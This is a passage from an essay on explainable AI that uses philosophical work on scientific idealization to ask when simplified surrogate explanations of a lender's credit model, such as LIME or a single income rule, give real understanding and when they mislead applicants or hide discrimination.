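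Martens and colleagues also criticise a list of the 100 most important features sent to an applicant who needed only $200 more income. A shorter explanation would have been more useful, because the list would have made the income shortfall harder to find. The warning therefore does not apply to all short explanations.

The examples in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) are invented, so they show how such harms could happen, not how often they do. The 2025 preprint describes poor explanations as leading to "actual harms". The published research note is a little more careful, referring instead to "risks" and calling for research on their frequency and severity.

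A regulator with access to a lender's model could sample refusal letters and count how many gave false reasons or left out a decisive one. Finding out whether the letters harmed applicants would be harder, because people who reapply successfully may differ in many ways from those who give up. To test this, a lender could randomly assign refused applicants to receive either the usual list of reasons or the same list with a sentence on which changes would be enough for approval. Comparing how many people in each group later obtained credit would show whether leaving out that sentence reduced applicants' chances of getting credit.

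## Philosophical arguments about simplification and understanding

A regulator who counted the false reasons in a lender's letters would still not know whether a partly false reason can help someone understand a decision. Philosophers of science have long debated a similar question, because scientists often explain things with statements they know to be false. On the traditional view, an explanation has to be true. Otherwise, the old theory that heat is a fluid would still count as an explanation of why things warm up. Most philosophers now accept that a person can understand something through a partly false account, but they disagree about which falsehoods are acceptable.

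### Useful falsehoods in science

The standard example is the ideal gas law:

$$PV = nRT$$

Here $P$ is a gas's pressure, $V$ its volume, $T$ its temperature, $n$ the amount of gas and $R$ a constant. The law treats a gas as particles that take up almost no space and do not attract one another. No such gas exists, yet the law helps people understand why the pressure in a tyre rises on a hot day.

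Physicists can check how much this falsehood matters. A more accurate equation adds a series of corrections to the ideal gas law to account for how particles interact. For air at room temperature and ordinary pressure, the corrections change the result by less than a tenth of a percent. At high pressure the corrections become large, and physicists use other laws.

The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls such idealizations "felicitous falsehoods". *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Páez, 2020) quotes her view that a model can be "true enough" if it is approximately true, is wrong only in irrelevant ways, or fails only in cases nobody cares about. What counts as true enough depends on the purpose. A subway map that distorts distances and tunnel routes is good for working out where to change trains but bad for judging whether two stations are within walking distance.

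Michael Strevens and Angela Potochnik disagree about what an idealization may distort. Strevens thinks it may distort only things that make no difference to the outcome. He accepts ignoring the forces between gas particles, for example, because doing so shows that those forces hardly matter at low pressure.

Potochnik also allows scientists to distort things that do make a difference, if doing so reveals a pattern they want to study. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, describes one of Potochnik's examples. Vampire bats must feed every night, and those that have fed share blood with those that have not. Biologists explain how this habit could evolve by treating it as a repeated game between two bats, in which returning favours is beneficial in the long run. Their model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Both assumptions are far from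 true, and population size and sexual reproduction do affect evolution, but ignoring them makes the benefit of returning favours easier to see.

The income rule also has a range in which it is exactly right. Among applicants with debts below 10,000 and no guarantor, the lender's model approves everyone who earns more than 40,000 and refuses everyone else. Outside that range, debts and guarantors make a difference, so the rule fails Strevens's standard as an account of all 100 applicants. It might pass Potochnik's if the reader wants to know only how income affects decisions and realises that other factors matter too.

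### Surrogates as idealized models

Páez argues that nobody can give a fully true explanation of a black box's decisions, so researchers should aim for understanding instead, which surrogates can provide. One objection is that understanding why something happened also requires the truth. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard gives the example of a man who thinks vandals burned down his house. The cause was faulty wiring, so he does not understand why it burned down. Páez replies with the example of an engineer who uses Newton's physics to investigate a collapsed bridge. Newton's physics is strictly false, but the engineer can still understand why the bridge fell.

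Both examples are convincing because the falsehoods are so different. The errors in Newton's laws are far too small to affect a bridge, while vandals had nothing to do with the fire. The income rule can resemble either case. If an applicant with low debts, no guarantor and an income of 30,000 is refused, the rule gives a real reason, because a higher income would have led to approval. If an applicant with a high income, high debts and a guarantor is approved, the rule is more like the story about vandals, because the model would have refused that person without the guarantor.

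An explanation can leave things out without saying anything false. Examples include the statement that a lender approves people with high incomes and low debts, and a shortened path through a decision tree. The claim that true explanations are impossible is therefore too strong, even though people cannot follow every step of a large network. Developers need a reason to choose a false explanation over a true but incomplete one.

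Páez defends only surrogates that are as faithful as possible, completely open about their limits and easy enough for their intended users to understand. Users may see an oversimplified surrogate as deceitful and lose trust in the original model. Páez is also wary of methods such as LIME when they only show how outputs vary with inputs, because they do not reveal the model's inner workings and are prone to oversimplification.

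Fleisher defends LIME against critics who say such methods produce only a false impression of understanding. The critics point out that LIME's surrogate model works differently from the black box and sometimes gives different outputs, and conclude that it probably provides little understanding. Fleisher accepts both facts but rejects the conclusion, because the ideal gas law also misdescribes how real gases work and makes some wrong predictions, yet still helps us understand them.

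According to Fleisher, LIME has the same benefits as a good scientific idealization. Its weighted sums are simple enough to follow, and it flags unimportant inputs by giving them a weight of zero. It also concentrates on small changes to a case, which people are most likely to be able to make. In one example, LIME showed that a classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A developer who knows this can predict that the classifier will mistake a husky in the snow for a wolf, even though the classifier itself doesn't use LIME's weighted sum.

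This argument shows that surrogates can provide understanding, but not that they usually do. As Fleisher words it, the critics' claim is about what is probable, so a few successes cannot refute it. Fleisher concedes that successful uses may currently be rare, partly because LIME and SHAP can disagree about which inputs mattered most.

The comparison with physics is weakest on whether people can tell what has been simplified. Physicists know that gas particles interact, so they recognise that the ideal gas law is deliberately false in setting those interactions to zero. An applicant whose LIME chart does not mention guarantors cannot tell whether having one would have made no difference or LIME left them out because it had reached its limit on the number of inputs.

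Fleisher also sets a stricter standard for justifying a decision to the person it affects. If a lender says it refused someone because of a low income, the low income must actually have caused the refusal. The defence of LIME therefore does not justify giving false reasons in a refusal letter.

### Whether readers know which parts are false

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, also compare surrogates to scientific models, but they see the resemblance as a reason for caution. Engineers can safely use Newton's physics because they know where it fails. For example, GPS satellites need corrections from Einstein's theory of relativity. A layperson who receives a surrogate as "the explanation" usually doesn't know where it fails. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that people must know where an approximation is accurate, where it breaks down and where its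 behaviour is uncertain in order to trust it.

The lender could meet this requirement by stating that the income rule is accurate for people with low debts and no guarantor, and unreliable for everyone else. Someone who sees only the rule cannot work this out.

Weighted sums can also hide how inputs interact. Mittelstadt and colleagues borrow an example about identifying a small creature. If it has six legs and four wings, it may be a bee. If it has three wings, it is probably a bee that has lost one, but if it has two, it may be a fly. It is a spider only if it has eight legs and no wings. One weight for wings and another for legs cannot represent this reasoning, because the importance of each feature depends on how much it changes and on the value of the other feature.

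Mittelstadt and colleagues argue from concepts and examples, without testing users. Later experiments by Xuan and colleagues support their worry about laypeople, but also suggest that pointing out an explanation's limits helps. The objection is therefore much stronger against surrogates whose limits are not stated, and Páez objects to those too.

The limits of a simplified explanation are harder to state when experts do not know them either. Knoks and Raleigh, in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, point out that someone who builds a simplified model of an economy chooses what to leave out and has some idea of how much it matters. But nobody knows how a large neural network turns its inputs into outputs, so nobody can say exactly what a surrogate leaves out or when the omissions will matter. Knoks and Raleigh still think surrogates can provide some real understanding, but they expect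 the worry about false understanding to remain until there is a principled way to distinguish useful simplifications from oversimplifications.

Fleisher replies to such doubts that scientists also know complex phenomena only through imperfect models, which they judge partly by their predictions. Developers have an advantage over biologists because they can run a network on any input and compare the result with the surrogate's, as TREPAN does. However, such tests cover only the kinds of input someone thought to try. In a study by Friedman and colleagues, simplified bracket networks matched the original almost perfectly on familiar patterns but not on new ones.

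A model can predict well without describing the mechanism correctly. Knoks and Raleigh describe an argument by the philosopher Juan Durán, who compares typical surrogates to Ptolemy's model of the planets. Ptolemy wrongly put the Earth at the centre, but his model still accounted for why planets sometimes seem to move backwards. The comparison is fair for surrogates that developers have tested only on outputs, without changing parts of the black box to check the mechanism.

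### Plausible accounts and selective ones

False explanations are especially hard to detect when they match what people expect. In 2016 the computer scientist Zachary Lipton warned that explanations produced after a decision could mislead people. Mittelstadt and colleagues recount that such an explanation might cite an irrelevant input, or an acceptable one that is a proxy for a legally protected trait. For example, a company could attribute a decision to someone's postcode when the postcode was a proxy for race. Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment with law students later showed that omitting race and gender from an explanation could win people's trust.

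Babic and Cohen (2023) call the leading explanation algorithms "insincere-by-design" because they produce explanations after the fact. The danger, however, comes from choosing explanations for how convincing they are. Explaining a decision afterward is not a problem in itself, since a doctor can accurately explain a diagnosis a week later.

People tend to give only one or two causes when they explain something, which partly answers critics who object to any incomplete explanation. According to Mittelstadt and colleagues, Tim Miller's 2017 review of research in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science found that people choose which causes to give based on what the listener wants to know. Listeners usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another. They can also ask follow-up questions, so an explanation that starts out too short can be expanded.

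Requiring explanations to be complete would rule out almost all the ones people give each other. Miller's findings support leaving causes out, but not inventing them. Someone who blames a fire on faulty wiring leaves out the oxygen in the room, but the wiring did start the fire. The income rule not only leaves causes out but also wrongly implies that the lender refuses everyone with a low income.

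What people normally do is also not always a good standard. Páez cites researchers who designed software to give plausible reasons for an AI's actions, partly on the grounds that people make up such reasons when pressed. Resembling people in this way does not make the software's reasons true. A refusal letter also gives an applicant no chance to ask follow-up questions, so a lender cannot rely on conversation to fill in what the letter leaves out.

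The conflict between truth and usefulness also appears in recent work on software that detects fake reviews. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) rejects both faithful explanations that nobody can use and user-friendly ones with little connection to what the model did. It supports judging explanations partly by how people interpret them in a particular setting. This is a useful addition to measuring fidelity but not a replacement, because people can find a false explanation clear and useful.

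### A test for deceptive simplification

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, proposes a way to tell legitimate idealizations from deceptive ones. One example is a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution from 2021. To save computing power, it treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. This assumption distorted the comparison between polluters by putting too much of the blame on farms, and it was later dropped. The ideal gas law is also false, but that hardly affects the quantities people use it to calculate.

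Sullivan's test examines five aspects of an explanation:

1. **Purpose:** what the explanation is for, and what it should be for in this setting.
2. **Practice:** how the developers simplify, and why that method suits the purpose.
3. **Ideals:** the values behind the method, such as keeping only what made a difference.
4. **Rules:** measurable checks of whether the explanation lives up to those ideals.
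5. **Presentation:** whether users understand the purpose and limits of what they see.

An idealization fails if it falls short on any of these or if they do not fit together. Suppose the lender wants to tell applicants why it refused them and, like Strevens, wants to distort only what made no difference. Sullivan suggests three possible rules for checking this. The strictest requires the explanation to match the model on every input, which the income rule fails because it matches on only 86 out of 100. A looser rule requires the explanation to match more often than some threshold. The income rule would pass a threshold of 80%, but Sullivan thinks even that may be too low and notes that users may want the actual reason for a decision, not the most probable one.

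The remaining rule, called elimination, checks whether the inputs that an explanation ignores really are irrelevant to a particular decision:

$$b(X - Y) = b(X) \quad \text{for every } Y \subset I_e$$

Here $b$ is the black box, $X$ is the full set of inputs, and $I_e$ is the set of inputs that the explanation treats as irrelevant. For the income rule, these are debt and the guarantor. Removing either or both must leave the decision unchanged.

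The result depends on what "removing" an input means. If it means treating the applicant as having no debt or no guarantor, the income rule passes for 84 of the 100 applicants. The rule also matches the model's decision for two approved applicants with high incomes, high debts and a guarantor, but it fails the test for them because the model would refuse them without the guarantor. If removing an input means that the decision must stay the same whatever its value, the income rule fails for all 100, because no income by itself guarantees approval or refusal. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with LIME. A credit model cannot assess someone without a salary, so measuring the importance of salary requires choosing another salary for comparison.

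Sullivan knew of no experimental test that captured elimination. However, the path-shortening algorithm that Izza and colleagues published in 2022 applies the stricter version to decision trees.

The income rule would be acceptable for some purposes if the lender also described its exceptions. The lender could tell a new employee that income is usually decisive, but that this summary is wrong for about one applicant in seven, all of whom have high debts or a guarantor. The employee would then know when to look further. However, a refused applicant given the same summary would still not know that a guarantor would be enough for approval.

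Sullivan finds that LIME, SHAP and counterfactual methods all risk failing the test if they aim for Strevens's kind of idealization. They might do better as a set of partial models, like the two incompatible models of chemical bonds that chemists use for different purposes. But Sullivan warns that giving several explanations could confuse non-engineers, and the interviews by Xuan and colleagues support this.

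The test does not specify who should decide the purpose of an explanation. A lender might choose a purpose that its letters to applicants already serve, such as reassuring them. The EU's Court of Justice has limited that choice for automated decisions by ruling that explanations must help people contest the decision.

### Understanding the model and understanding the world

An accurate explanation of a model can still mislead people who take it as an explanation of the world. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that a model's complexity does not limit how much it can teach people about the world. As Knoks and Raleigh explain, how much people can learn depends on the evidence connecting the model to what it predicts. On this view, a network that detects skin cancer can help people understand how to classify moles, but one that guesses sexual orientation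 from faces does not help them understand how orientation relates to appearance.

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, develop this point for scientists who use explanations of AI models to learn about nature. They describe a chain of approximations:

$$f \leftarrow h^{*} \leftarrow g^{*}$$

Here $f$ is the real phenomenon, $h^{*}$ is a model trained to predict it, and $g^{*}$ is an explanation of the model. Scientists can check that the model predicts the phenomenon's outcomes and that the explanation matches the model, but neither check shows that the model reaches its predictions in the way that nature produces the outcomes. According to Oh and Jin, better predictions and more faithful explanations would not show this either. Scientists need other evidence, such as experiments on the phenomenon itself.

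Suppose the lender's model predicts repayment perfectly and the lender publishes its full rule. Readers would know that the model approves anyone with a guarantor, but not whether guarantors make people repay or whether people who can find one tend to have families who help them in a crisis. The rule could suggest either idea for researchers to test. Oh and Jin accept this use, provided researchers judge such ideas against existing theory or new evidence.

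This objection applies just as much to a complete explanation as to a simplified one, but a short explanation in everyday words can make the mistake easier to make. The child-welfare screener who saw missing dates of birth labelled "protective" mistook a fact about the model for a claim about a child's safety.

Advice to applicants requires some knowledge of both the model and the world. Sullivan points out that an explanation of how a model works can leave out connections between inputs that the model ignores, but advice on how to get a better decision cannot. If a model rewards both a high income and a long time in the same job, advice to earn 5,000 more may be correct about the model, but following it could lead to another refusal if the applicant has to change jobs to earn more.

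Advice may also leave out the main reason for a decision when that reason is something the applicant cannot change, such as age. Sullivan accepts this as long as the lender makes clear that it is giving advice and not explaining the decision. Without that condition, the lender could use helpful advice to conceal discrimination.

### Too simple for which question

An explanation can be detailed enough for one question and too simple for another. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) builds this into its definition of an explanation, which is a simpler model designed to answer a chosen set of questions about a system. The error of an explanation $e$ is then its average error on those questions:

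$$R(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\, D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q)\big)$$

Here $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the system's true answer to a question $q$, $S_e(q)$ is the answer that follows from the explanation, and $D$ measures the difference between them. The weights $\mu$ represent each question's relevance. Ordinary fidelity is the special case in which the only questions are what the model decides for each applicant.

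The lender's model rejects 42 of the 100 applicants. The table shows how well four rules predict what the model would decide for those 42 if their circumstances changed.

| Rule given as the explanation | Matches on all 100 applicants today | Correct for the 42 if they found a guarantor | Correct for the 42 if they paid off their debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above 40,000, otherwise refused | 86 | 8 | 42 |
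| Income above 40,000 and debt below 10,000, otherwise refused | 92 | 0 | 42 |
| Income above 40,000, or a guarantor | 92 | 42 | 42 |
| The full rule | 100 | 42 | 42 |

The two rules with 92 matches differ greatly in their usefulness to someone thinking of asking a relative to act as guarantor, because one is wrong about all 42 people and the other is right about all of them. The income rule has lower fidelity than either but does better on this question than the rule about income and debt. It is also as good as the full rule at predicting what would happen if people paid off their debts, although it does not mention debt.

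Miller's point that people ask why one thing happened instead of another also implies that whether a simple explanation is enough depends on the question. Suppose a woman with an income of 30,000, low debts and no guarantor asks why a lender refused her but approved her sister, who differs only in earning 45,000. "Your income" is a complete answer. If she asks why the lender approved a colleague who earns the same but has a guarantor, the answer is the guarantor, because a rule about income can't explain the difference.

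When questions are chosen narrowly, several incompatible explanations may answer them equally well. If people only asked what would happen if refused applicants paid off their debts, all four rules in the table would get a perfect score. An applicant who only wanted to know this could use any of the rules, but an auditor would have to ask about guarantors to find out which one the lender was using.
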